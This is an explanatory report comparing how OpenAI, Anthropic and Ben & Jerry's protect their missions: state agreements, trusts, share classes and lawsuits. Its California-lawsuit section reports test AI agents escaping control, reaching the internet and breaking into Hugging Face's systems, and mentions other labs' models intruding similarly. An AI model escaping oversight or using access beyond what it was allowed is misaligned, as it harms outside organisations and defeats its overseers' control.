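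OpenAI is based in San Francisco, and a California law makes the state's attorney general responsible for protecting charitable assets. The law covers nonprofits that operate in California even if they are organised elsewhere. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the contract that ended the state's review, cites this law as the source of Attorney General Rob Bonta's authority.

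The two attorneys general had power over the restructuring because a nonprofit controlled OpenAI; neither supervises PBCs as such. The nonprofit was about to give up much of its control over a very valuable business, and if it accepted too little in return, either official could sue to protect its charitable interests. OpenAI could not easily wait out a long lawsuit, because its late-2024 funding would become debt if the restructuring failed.

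### The campaign against the restructuring

Under OpenAI's plan of December 2024, the PBC would have run the business, and the nonprofit would have had a minority stake and a staff for charitable work in areas such as health care and education. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, published in April 2025, urged the two attorneys general to stop the plan. It argued that control over the development of advanced AI was part of the nonprofit's charitable purpose, so giving up that control would violate the directors' duties and exceed the nonprofit's legal powers. The letter also warned the attorneys general that they would lose much of their ability to protect the public, since they supervise charities and the charity would no longer control the business.

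In May OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. Not For Private Gain replied that the new company's directors would still have no primary duty to the mission unless its charter gave them one. Another group had sent Bonta a petition against the restructuring, and OpenAI (2025) answered it in a letter that month, saying that the company was obeying the law and that many of the petition's arguments were based on factual errors.

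The campaigns may well have had some influence, but it is hard to tell how much. The final terms included a limited version of the charter duty that the campaigners had said was missing. However, Jennings had begun her review six months before the open letter, and her department credits the change of plan to pressure from her and Bonta. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, also acknowledged changing the plan in discussion with the two states.

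### What OpenAI agreed to

California set its terms in a contract with OpenAI dated October 27, 2025. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings set much the same terms in a Statement of No Objection issued the next day.

The Foundation holds special shares, called Class N stock, that give it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors. Both the Foundation and the shareholders can remove directors. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the PBC's charter lets shareholders remove a director by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation opposes a removal, the other shareholders need about nine-tenths of the remaining stock to pass it. Removal will become easier if OpenAI's sale of new shares shrinks the Foundation's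 stake, but the Foundation would still choose the replacements.

The Foundation received 26% of the PBC's stock, worth about $130 billion at the time, and a warrant entitling it to more shares if the stock rises at least tenfold within 15 years. In return, it gave up its right to all profits above the investors' caps. The Foundation's power over the board comes from the Class N stock, and it would keep that power with a much smaller financial stake. Fortune's (2026) statement that the Foundation had given up 74% of its control confuses ownership with control. California's contract doesn't fix the Foundation's share at 26% or any other figure.

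The PBC's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission on "safety and security issues", not shareholders' financial interests.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The PBC also had to sign a contract that in effect gives the committee the right to approve the PBC's safety decisions. The committee's chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the PBC's board but can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

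The Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of the following:

- a change of control of the PBC
- a change to the PBC's mission
- a charter amendment that removes its sole right to appoint directors or materially weakens the Class N stock
- moving either headquarters out of California

Senior PBC staff must also be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year.

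### The mission-only rule

This rule is the biggest difference between OpenAI and an ordinary PBC. Suppose OpenAI's safety team asks for three more months to test a new model. Directors of an ordinary PBC would have to weigh the lost revenue against the risk, but OpenAI's directors have to ignore the revenue. Minutes showing that they refused the tests to meet a sales target would be evidence of a breach. The directors could still argue that an early release serves humanity, and a plaintiff would have trouble proving that they didn't believe it.

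Neither agreement defines "safety and security issues" precisely. The term covers everything the safety committee decides, but Not For Private Gain calls it unfortunate that the term doesn't expressly cover other decisions where profit and the mission may conflict, such as lobbying. In those decisions, OpenAI's directors balance interests as the directors of any other PBC do.

The rule might also face a legal challenge. The PBC statute requires directors to balance three interests, but OpenAI's charter forbids them to consider two of the three on certain questions. California's contract describes the rule as consistent with section 141(a) of Delaware's corporate law, which lets a charter alter how a board manages the company. An investor who lost money because of a delayed release could argue that the balancing requirement overrides the charter. A judge would probably hesitate to strike down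 a clause that Delaware's attorney general had demanded, but no court has decided the question.

If the rule is valid, it could help small shareholders. The 2% ownership threshold in section 367 applies to suits to enforce directors' duty to balance interests, while a suit over this rule would accuse directors of balancing when they should not have. An OpenAI employee with a few shares could therefore argue that the threshold doesn't apply, though OpenAI would surely dispute this.

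| | Ordinary Delaware PBC | OpenAI Group PBC |
|---|---|---|
| Directors' duty on safety | Balance the mission with other interests | Consider only the mission |
| Who appoints directors | Usually the shareholders | The Foundation alone |
| Who outside the board can halt a release | Nobody, unless the company arranges it | The Foundation's safety committee |
| Report on the mission | Every two years, to shareholders | Every year, to the public |
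| Changing the mission | Board proposal and shareholder vote | Also needs the Foundation's written approval and notice to California |
| Role of the state | None in enforcing the mission | Can enforce the agreements and supervise the Foundation |

### How the terms can be enforced or changed

California can take a dispute over its contract to the Superior Court in San Francisco. To enforce a specific promise, such as the annual public report, the state wouldn't have to prove that any director acted in bad faith, and the business judgment rule would give OpenAI little protection.

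The states can also use charity law against the Foundation's directors, who owe their duties to the mission and the public. In principle, an attorney general could sue them for leaving a reckless PBC director in place, or for letting a dangerous model go ahead because stopping it would cost money. Jennings has said that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom". Such a case would be harder to win than one over a missing report, because the directors could say they had used their judgment.

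If the Foundation notified Bonta that it planned to approve a sale of the company, he would have three weeks to review the plan, but he would need a legal ground to stop it. The contract doesn't expressly require notice of a change to the mission-only rule, although removing the rule would breach another term. Delaware is entitled to advance notice of any significant change in governance, which would presumably include a change to that rule.

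California's contract ends only if both sides agree in writing. OpenAI therefore can't end it alone, but a future attorney general could release OpenAI without a judge's approval. The Foundation's control under the contract lasts only while it holds the Class N stock, which its board may decide to give up. If the board gave up the stock for less than it was worth, the states could accuse the directors of wasting a charitable asset.

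The only parties to the contract are the attorney general and the nonprofit. Employees, donors and members of the public who think OpenAI has broken its promises will probably have to persuade one of the states to act.

### Would the Foundation ever sue?

On paper, the Foundation seems well suited to enforce the mission under section 367. It owns thirteen times the 2% stake it needs to sue, its purpose is the mission, and it can afford lawyers. It also has a separate contract with the PBC, which it could enforce without meeting any ownership threshold.

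In practice the Foundation would be deciding whether to sue its own directors. When the restructuring took effect, everyone on the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. The agreements required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who had previously worked at the US government's AI standards centre. He joined the safety committee and is only a non-voting observer on the PBC's board, so he appears to meet the requirement, but he and Kolter can't outvote the rest of the Foundation's board.

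Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties. The training may remind them which role they are in, but they would still have to conclude, as Foundation directors, that they had failed as PBC directors. The Foundation also has a financial reason to hesitate to sue, since damaging OpenAI would leave the Foundation with less to give away. Not For Private Gain adds that the warrant rewards fast growth, which could influence the safety committee's decisions about releases.

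Even a fully independent Foundation would rarely need to sue, because it can replace the PBC's directors by a vote of its own board. A suit by a dissenting Foundation director is more plausible. California lets a charity's dissenting directors sue, and neither Kolter nor Christiano would be suing himself, since neither is a PBC director. Either might therefore be able to bring a case if the Foundation's other directors overruled them on a dangerous model.

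### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, Bonta sued the Foundation and the PBC in San Francisco. The case centres on a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. While OpenAI was testing experimental models, hundreds of AI agents running on them reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems over about two and a half days.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack foreseeable. It accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, while assuring the public they were under strict control. OpenAI had admitted to the Attorney General's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also accuses the company of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public information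 and redacted messages.

The complaint's title page cites unfair competition and public nuisance law. California's unfair competition law covers misleading statements to the public, and a public nuisance is, roughly, something that endangers or interferes with a whole community. Neither claim depends on a company's mission, so the state could bring the same claims against Meta. In the opening pages, the state accuses OpenAI of putting growth ahead of safety but does not mention the 2025 agreement or the Foundation's charitable duties.

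Bonta had good reasons to rely on ordinary law. The state can try to prove deception by comparing what OpenAI told the public with what it did. Proving a breach of the mission-only rule would require knowing what the PBC's directors had considered, and the state is still trying to get documents. The decisions that led to the attack may never have reached the board. The 2025 contract leaves both sides free to bring other claims, so the state can still turn to the contract later.

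California is seeking an injunction, an order to remove the danger, and civil penalties. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) describes the money as damages, but civil penalties punish a defendant rather than compensate victims. If the court ordered OpenAI to test its models more safely, the order would do more for the mission than a shareholder could expect to achieve by suing over balancing.

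OpenAI responded that Bonta appeared to "single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It said it took the problem seriously and had worked constructively with his office. The complaint about unequal treatment has some merit, since models from Anthropic and Meta also broke into other organisations' systems, but it does not rebut the charge that OpenAI misled people about its own safeguards.

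The case is still at an early stage. *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026) reports that Bonta was still explaining it to the public in his newsletter on November 22. Florida's Attorney General had already sued both OpenAI entities in June over the safety of ChatGPT, relying on consumer protection and common law, which required no agreement with OpenAI.

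### Whether the safeguards work

The Hugging Face attack was a serious test of the 2025 terms, and outsiders can't tell whether the safety committee was involved. Not For Private Gain (2026), a term-by-term review of OpenAI's compliance, reports that on June 27 OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that the tests didn't need to stop. After the agents crashed a server, the company repaired it and resumed testing on July 7. The committee's power to halt releases did not apply because OpenAI had not released the models. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models and could have demanded safer tests, but only if someone had told it about the problem.

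Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in a Philadelphia Inquirer article (2025), because it had never imposed its values on the business. That was a little unfair even then, since the nonprofit's board had dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, though he was reinstated. Kolter has since testified in Musk's case that the committee formally asked for two models to be delayed, and that its requests for information delayed others. He said nobody had resisted. This is evidence that the committee has some effect, but it's difficult to judge how much without knowing which models it delayed or why.

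The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the PBC. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". The states also have limited resources. The Foundation must pay for experts to help Bonta review the transactions that require 21 days' notice, but not for help with everyday supervision.

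Political incentives might also lead the attorneys general to ask for less than they could get. California's contract begins with several paragraphs about jobs, taxes and economic growth, and OpenAI's first promise in it is to keep its headquarters in the state. Delaware depends on companies choosing to organise there. In *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025), one of its senators praised the deal partly for strengthening the state's position in corporate governance. But Bonta sued OpenAI a year later, so the desire for jobs has not made him passive. An ambitious politician may also gain from suing an unpopular company, which makes OpenAI's complaint about being singled out harder to dismiss.

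The terms came from a private negotiation, and some of the most important details are still secret, including the document that defines the safety committee's powers. The alternative was a lawsuit that the states might have lost. OpenAI's letter to Bonta shows that the scope of his authority was in dispute. Not For Private Gain considers the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first plan but still contrary to the nonprofit's mission, partly because the nonprofit lost its right to govern any future artificial general intelligence. That seems fair, given what the states could realistically have won in court.

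Legislation could give attorneys general firmer rules to enforce, though companies may respond by promising less. Under SB 53, a California law on AI safety, OpenAI can face penalties if it breaks its published safety framework. In May 2026, OpenAI published a new framework to comply with that law and European rules. According to Not For Private Gain, this framework is weaker than OpenAI's existing voluntary policy and largely covers models deployed outside the company. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, by contrast, were running on models OpenAI was still testing internally.

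## Anthropic: a trust, five classes of shares and the outside shareholder

Two attorneys general could set terms for OpenAI because a charity controlled it. No state official had that power over Anthropic, because no charity ever controlled it. The company instead created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses most of the directors, to protect its mission. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it also gave its founders a single share that carries a majority of the general shareholder vote.

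### What the trust can do

The trust is a purpose trust, meaning it serves a purpose and has no named beneficiaries. It has seats for five trustees, four of which were filled in late October 2026. Trustees own no Anthropic stock, serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Neil Shah, the head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The others are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Kahn (2026) reported Stubbs's appointment in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*.

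The trust owns one Class T share, which lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the trust has no authority over strategy or day-to-day management. If the trustees thought that Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, they could advise the board against it or replace the four directors they elect, whereas the safety committee of OpenAI's Foundation can halt a release itself.

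A Wall Street Journal article, published in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), reported that the trust can also block important decisions. This power is probably indirect, because Class T stock has no vote on general shareholder matters. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst loops, the charter in force shortly before the share sale required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trust's directors would then have time to object.

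The trustees have not always used their power promptly. One of the trust's seats on the board became vacant in May 2026, and they had not filled it by October 7. During those months the trust's directors held only three of the six occupied seats, although the trust was entitled to a majority, and the charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of an earlier charter, had already criticized the trust for being slow to replace two departed trustees and to fill a board seat.

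### Who can enforce a trust without beneficiaries

A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue a trustee for ignoring its terms, and unless its purpose is charitable, the attorney general normally has no role in enforcing it. Delaware therefore lets the document that creates the trust name someone to enforce it. If no one named in the document is willing and able to act, the Court of Chancery can appoint someone.

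Anthropic's trust agreement gives this right to the company and to some of its shareholders. A group of shareholders qualifies if it has held "a sufficient percentage of the company's equity for a sufficient period of time", according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), which lawyers who worked on the trust published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The paper does not give the percentage or the period.

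The agreement was private until October 26, 2026, when Anthropic filed it with its application to sell shares (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Anyone considering a suit can now read the agreement's exact conditions. Even a low ownership requirement would exclude nearly everyone, since 0.1% of Anthropic was worth about $1.3 billion after its first day of trading.

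*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* raises the concern that this clause is a loophole, because investors might use it to control the trustees. The clause probably gives them less power than that. Someone who enforces a trust can ask a judge to make the trustees follow the agreement, but judges seldom interfere with an honest decision that the agreement leaves to the trustees. A trustee who chose a director known for caution would therefore have a good defence, although one who took money from a competitor in return for a board appointment would be in serious trouble.

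A more serious weakness is that the people who can enforce the trust have little reason to make it more protective of safety. The company acts through its board, and directors are unlikely to complain in court that the trustees who chose them supervise them too loosely. The shareholders whose stakes are large and long-standing enough to let them sue are mostly founders and investors. Members of the public, who are supposed to benefit from Anthropic's mission, cannot sue unless they are among those shareholders. Even a successful suit would bind only the trustees. A judge might order them to fill a vacant board seat, for instance, but that would not stop the release of a model.

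### Five classes of shares

Anthropic completed its share sale on November 20, 2026. It sold 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). That total includes shares that the underwriting banks had an option to buy. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of non-voting Class N stock at the same price.

The table shows the share classes in the October 26 filing. Their terms had not changed in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began.

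| Class | Votes | Economic rights | Holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total while Class F exists | Full | The public, founders and other shareholders |
| E | Only on certain limited matters | None | Employees other than the founders |
| F | 50.1% of the general vote, including elections for directors the trust doesn't choose | None | A company owned by the seven founders, which holds the only share |
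| N | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google |
| T | Elects and removes a majority of the board; no general vote | None | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds the only share |

Class N shares generally become Class A shares when their owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Anthropic has put Class N shares worth about 5% of the company into its own Public Benefit Fund, so that stake adds no votes for the mission. Two other charitable shareholders have irrevocably given Amodei the right to vote their stock, according to Rijo. A foundation may therefore own Anthropic stock without having an independent vote.

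The founders' Class F share keeps its 50.1% of the votes however many new shares Anthropic issues. Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, which carry additional votes. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but Lichtenberg points out that they could give away 98% and still have a say over the controlling vote.

That vote ends once the company that holds the share has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. Public shareholders would then decide general votes, but the trust would still choose most of the board because Class T has no expiry date.

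If the remaining founders can't reach a majority on how to vote, the Class F votes are generally divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Seven founders can't tie if they all vote yes or no, but six could. Outside shareholders would have little influence over the result unless the founders failed to reach a majority.

### Who can overrule the trust

Shareholders once had a way to change the trust without the trustees' consent, which Anthropic's lawyers called a failsafe against trustees who misused their power. According to the entry *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* on Longterm Wiki, a reference site that uses AI to check its entries, one route initially required 75% of the voting power, and the other required majorities of both the founders' stock and the investors' preferred stock. The 75% threshold rose to 85% in November 2025.

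Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that Anthropic had never shown the trust could do anything shareholders opposed. The complaint was fair while the thresholds were secret. But Amazon and Google, which were among the largest investors, could not have used the 75% route because it excluded non-voting preferred stock and they held no voting shares in 2024.

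According to loops, the charter no longer let shareholders override the trust by October 2026, though loops assumed that the trust agreement still contained some way to dissolve the trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as large majorities of other shareholders.

The new structure lets insiders overrule the trust. Mowshowitz, who read the October filing closely, concludes that the founders can do so if the employees support them. The founders would apparently need the employees' Class E votes, which Popular AI says cover "specified protections". Under the old rule, weakening the trust would probably have required the consent of large outside investors. Those investors now seem to have lost the power to weaken or defend it.

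The trust and the founders can still block each other on ordinary charter amendments. The board, where the trust's directors should have a majority, must propose an amendment. Shareholders must then approve it, and the founders control that vote. Anthropic therefore can't give up its public benefit corporation (PBC) status unless both the board and the founders agree. The private equity firm used a merger to rewrite Bruce DiDonato's LLC agreement, but the founders could not easily do the same to Anthropic's charter, because a merger also needs the board's approval.

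### An outside holder with $3 million of stock

Suppose a retired engineer bought about 33,000 Class A shares at $90 each in late November 2026, for roughly $3 million. She comes to believe that Anthropic's board is approving new models without taking safety tests seriously.

#### Voting

An outside shareholder can vote against directors and support a shareholder resolution on safety, but neither will succeed without the founders' votes. Lichtenberg cites the filing's warning that the votes of Class A holders will usually make no difference. She has no vote on the four directors the trust chooses. But a resolution that won most of the outside votes would embarrass the board, and the founders might not want to be seen ignoring it. She can also sell her shares, which may protect her better than voting.

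#### Inspecting records

As a shareholder, she can demand the minutes of board meetings and the papers that directors received if she has some evidence of possible wrongdoing. Anthropic's models have broken into other organisations' systems during tests, which is a reasonable starting point, but she would have to connect those incidents to something the directors did or failed to do. She could inspect any advice from the trustees that was among the directors' papers, but probably not the trustees' own correspondence, because the trust is separate from the company and its files are not company records.

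She can also read Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year, twice as often as the law requires. It measures progress towards five goals and ends with comments from the trust. The first goal is that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved", and others include stronger democracy and shared prosperity.

These goals are more useful to her than a general promise to benefit humanity, but the board could cite the last two to justify releasing a model quickly. A more specific claim in the report, such as that a particular test was completed, would be better evidence if the minutes contradicted it.

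#### Suing over the balancing

Her shares are worth more than the $2 million that section 367 requires, so she can sue alone over the directors' balancing. She would lose that right only if the share price fell by about a third or more before she filed. She would probably still lose the case, because section 365(b) protects decisions by informed directors with no personal stake.

The trust, which is meant to make directors more independent of investors, also strengthens that defence by making it harder for an investor to show that the directors are biased. In a derivative suit, she would have to show that at least four of the seven directors could not consider her complaint impartially. Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, have very large stakes in Anthropic, but they are only two of the seven, and owning stock doesn't create a conflict by itself. Trustees with no financial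 interest choose four of the others.

The outside shareholder could not sue the trust as a controlling shareholder just because it left complacent directors in place. SB 21, the 2025 Delaware law, generally treats anyone with the right to elect a majority of the board as a controlling shareholder. That probably includes the trust, even though it has no money at stake. Controlling shareholders must not use their power disloyally, but they generally have no duty to use it.

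#### Going through the trust

To enforce the trust agreement, the outside shareholder would have to join a group that met its ownership and holding requirements. The public could not buy Anthropic shares until November 19, 2026, so she would not qualify at first if the shares had to be held for a year or more. She would also need partners who owned far more stock than she did.

Writing to the trustees would be much cheaper. If she found minutes showing that the directors had ignored a failed test, the trustees could remove their four directors without proving that anyone had broken the law. They don't have to answer her letter, but they may be the only people outside the company's management who can act on evidence too weak for a court.

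#### Where she could sue

Most large Delaware companies have a clause in their charter or bylaws, allowed by state law, that requires shareholders to bring suits over directors' duties in Delaware courts. Anthropic's charter and bylaws are public as exhibits 3.1 to 3.5 to its October filing, and the outside shareholder's lawyer would check them before suing. Delaware law does not let a company bar these claims from the state's own courts, so Anthropic could not force her into arbitration as SpaceX does with its shareholders. A clause requiring her to sue in the Court of Chancery would make little difference to her, because she would probably want to sue there anyway.

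### The company's case

Anthropic created the trust because it thought PBC status was not enough. Shareholders normally elect a PBC's directors, and only shareholders can sue them over how they balance competing interests, so directors may find it easiest to satisfy investors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company wanted to give directors the right accountability and incentives when their decisions would have consequences far beyond Anthropic.

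This is a good answer to a gap in the statute. The trustees can choose directors who are likely to decide well, whereas a lawsuit comes after a decision and has to meet demanding legal tests. Anthropic (2026) calls the trust a check on how it develops and deploys AI, and stresses that trustees are independent of its managers and investors. Trustees don't lose money if the share price falls after they vote to replace a director.

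The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* says Anthropic prepared the founders' share partly to protect its leaders from outside shareholders' pressure. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that the company then asked its existing shareholders to approve it. A bidder can't take over Anthropic by buying every share the public owns. If the founders delay a model for safety reasons and the share price falls, angry shareholders can't vote them out.

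But the share would protect the founders just as well if they stopped caring about safety, or if they still cared about it but became convinced that Anthropic had to release models faster than its rivals. The mission would then depend on the trust, which the founders could overrule with the employees' help.

### Why critics think the trust is weak

Publishing the trust agreement has answered part of the early criticism about secrecy. Criticism of the trustees is harder to answer. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. Its current trustees know a great deal about economics, public health and national security, but none built a career in AI safety research. Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees, did have such a career, and he now sits on the board of OpenAI's Foundation.

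A trustee doesn't need to be able to test a model. Bernanke's experience of running an institution that had to make unpopular decisions under pressure may be more useful than technical knowledge when a powerful chief executive insists on a release. But trustees have to recognise a dangerous decision before they can respond to it. If they rely on Anthropic's managers to explain the technology, they may learn of a problem only when those managers think there is one.

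Critics also complain about the directors the trust has chosen. One, quoted in the forum discussion *What could be more topical on the EAF*, calls the trust and the board weak and influenced by investors, and notes that at least one of the trust's directors had shown no concern about catastrophic risks from AI. In October 2026, the directors it had chosen included Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. They have plenty of experience running large organisations, and Narasimhan works in an industry where regulators require years of safety tests. But outsiders have little evidence that the trust has ever made Anthropic do something its founders didn't want.

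Even so, the trust may not be powerless. The founders may consider its views before any open disagreement, and they say they share its aims. Fried and Reiter, whose paper Fortune (2026) describes, worry about the opposite problem, that guardians of a mission can harm investors and defeat the mission as well.

### Employees and amoral drift

Hart and Zingales use "amoral drift" to mean a company's slide towards profit even when many of its owners would prefer it to behave better. In their example, a bidder buys out small shareholders and drops the company's social commitments. Anthropic largely avoids this danger because nobody can buy control of it on the stock market.

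The founders' share doesn't address the pressure from employees with equity that the *Harvard Law Review* chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes. These employees get richer when the company grows, and it can't function without them, so they can push it towards profit even if outside shareholders have no power.

Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, reported a large share sale in *Form 4* (Rao, 2026), a disclosure that company insiders must file. On November 27, Rao used options to buy 830,000 shares at about $1.30 each and sold the same number at roughly $90 to $92, gaining about $74 million before tax. Rao still had about 2 million shares and directly held options on another 11 million, so a decision that halved the share price would cost Rao nearly $600 million. Rao may well support such a decision if safety required it, but few people ever have to make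 that choice. Most employees have far less stock, though for many of them it is probably still most of their wealth.

Class E stock gives these employees a formal role in deciding the trust's future. The shares have no economic rights, but the people who vote them can also own Class A stock. If the trustees tried to stop a profitable release and the founders wanted to overrule them, these employees would have a financial reason to side with the founders. Many would also trust the founders' judgment more than that of trustees they had never met. OpenAI's employees, who had no vote, got their way in November 2023 by threatening to leave, whereas Anthropic's could do so by voting.

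The chapter's argument has limits, though. Anthropic's founders and many of its early employees left other jobs because they worried about AI, and employees are better placed than outsiders to notice when a company cuts corners. If the founders wanted to weaken the trust for commercial reasons, a workforce that still believed in the mission could refuse to support them, and its vote could be the trust's best protection.

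How employees vote on the trust depends heavily on whom Anthropic hires as it grows. People who join a company worth $1.3 trillion have more varied motives than those who joined a small laboratory with an uncertain future, and the newcomers will eventually outnumber the early staff. Employees who join a rival lose their Class E stock, according to Rijo. This keeps competitors' staff from voting on the trust, but a safety researcher who leaves for another laboratory in protest also loses the right to vote against the change that prompted the resignation.

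## Ben & Jerry's: an independent board enforces a contract

Anthropic's trust chooses most of the company's directors. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the Vermont ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it promised by contract that independent directors would hold most of the seats on the Ben & Jerry's board. The independent directors have since sued twice to enforce that contract.

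### The bargain of 2000

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in 1978 and ran it as an activist business. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value, and buyers were interested. Unilever offered $43.60 a share, or $326 million in all (Unilever, 2000).

To win the company, Unilever agreed to divide control of it. The legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, describe the division:

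- Unilever kept financial and operational control, along with every power the agreement didn't give to the board. It also chose the chief executive, after consulting the board in good faith.
- The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. It could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark, for example, if most directors reasonably thought the licence would damage the brand's essential character.
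- The board also directed the company's charitable giving, which had to continue for at least ten years. Much of the money went to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a separate nonprofit.

Nine of the eleven board seats belonged to independent directors, who chose their own successors. Unilever promised not to remove any of them unless a majority of the independent directors asked in writing. Its chief lawyer said Unilever could not simply wait out the deal.

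The mission needed a contract because Unilever became the only shareholder, so nobody else could have brought a derivative suit.

In section 9.10 of the merger agreement, the parties agreed in advance that a breach would cause irreparable damage and that Ben & Jerry's could get an injunction and an order to perform the contract. Food Online (2000) reported that two members of the board could also sue Unilever at Unilever's expense.

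But it belonged to two directors and not to the whole board, which had not signed the merger agreement. Ben & Jerry's had signed it, but Unilever was about to own the company, so it was unclear who could sue in the company's name if Unilever broke its promises.

### The decision on Israel

For two decades the board and Unilever settled their disagreements in private. In 2008, by the board's account, the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and Unilever dropped the plan after the board objected. The directors sometimes considered suing during those years but never did.

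The public conflict began over Israel. Avi Zinger had held a licence since the late 1980s to make and sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel and in the territory it controls beyond its 1967 borders. In July 2020 the board resolved to end sales in Israeli settlements in that territory. Zinger could not easily comply, because Israeli law forbids businesses to discriminate between customers by location. On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

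The board did not even control the wording of that announcement. It wanted no mention of continued sales in Israel, but the chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a sentence saying that Ben & Jerry's would stay there "through a different arrangement". The directors had to tell NBC that the statement did not reflect their position.

Several American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities, and Zinger sued both companies. In June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him the Israeli business, including rights to the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the trademarks. This let him permanently sell the ice cream in Israel and the disputed territory.

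### The first suit, 2022

The board sued on July 5, 2022, in federal court in Manhattan. It claimed that Unilever had broken the merger agreement by transferring the business without the board's consent, and asked for an injunction.

Judge Andrew Carter refused an injunction in August because Ben & Jerry's had not shown that the sale would cause it irreparable harm, Just Food reported. The parties had agreed in 2000 that any breach would cause such harm, but that was evidently not enough. By the time the board sued, Unilever had also announced that the sale was complete. An injunction might have been easier to get if the board had known of the deal in time to sue before then.

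In September the board added claims that Unilever was withholding charitable money and directors' pay. The two sides settled in December, so the court never decided whether the sale broke the contract.

Zinger kept the business, but Unilever promised in the settlement to respect the board's authority and to work in good faith to protect the mission. It also agreed to pay $5 million to human rights groups chosen by Anuradha Mittal, the board's chair. Her choices needed Unilever's consent, which it could not unreasonably withhold. Unilever also promised to buy almonds from a Palestinian cooperative, and a 2023 amendment set the payments at $2 million a year for at least ten years.

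### The second suit and the end of the old board

The settlement soon caused a new dispute. Mittal chose two organisations that supported boycotting Israel, and Unilever refused to consent. In March 2024 an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. Mittal chose two more, and Unilever refused again.

In November 2024 the board sued Unilever for breaching the settlement. It claimed that Unilever had blocked the donations, failed to pay for the almonds, stopped four statements about Gaza and threatened to dismantle the board. Unilever denied the claims.

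The plaintiffs expanded their complaint as the conflict grew. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a brief filed jointly with the directors, presents the plaintiffs' account. They allege that Unilever blocked a 2025 Inauguration Day post because it mentioned Donald Trump. They also allege that Unilever pushed out the chief executive, Dave Stever, for cooperating with the board, after an executive told him, "You need to fix your board."

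The Foundation had received more than $68 million over 24 years without an audit. Unilever demanded one during the lawsuit and then withheld funding, saying the trustees were resisting basic oversight. The plaintiffs say the audit found no wrongdoing and was a pretext.

Greenfield left the company in September 2025, saying that Unilever had destroyed the independence it once promised (Chapman, 2025, *Jerry of Ben & Jerry's quits, claiming Unilever has destroyed 'independence'*).

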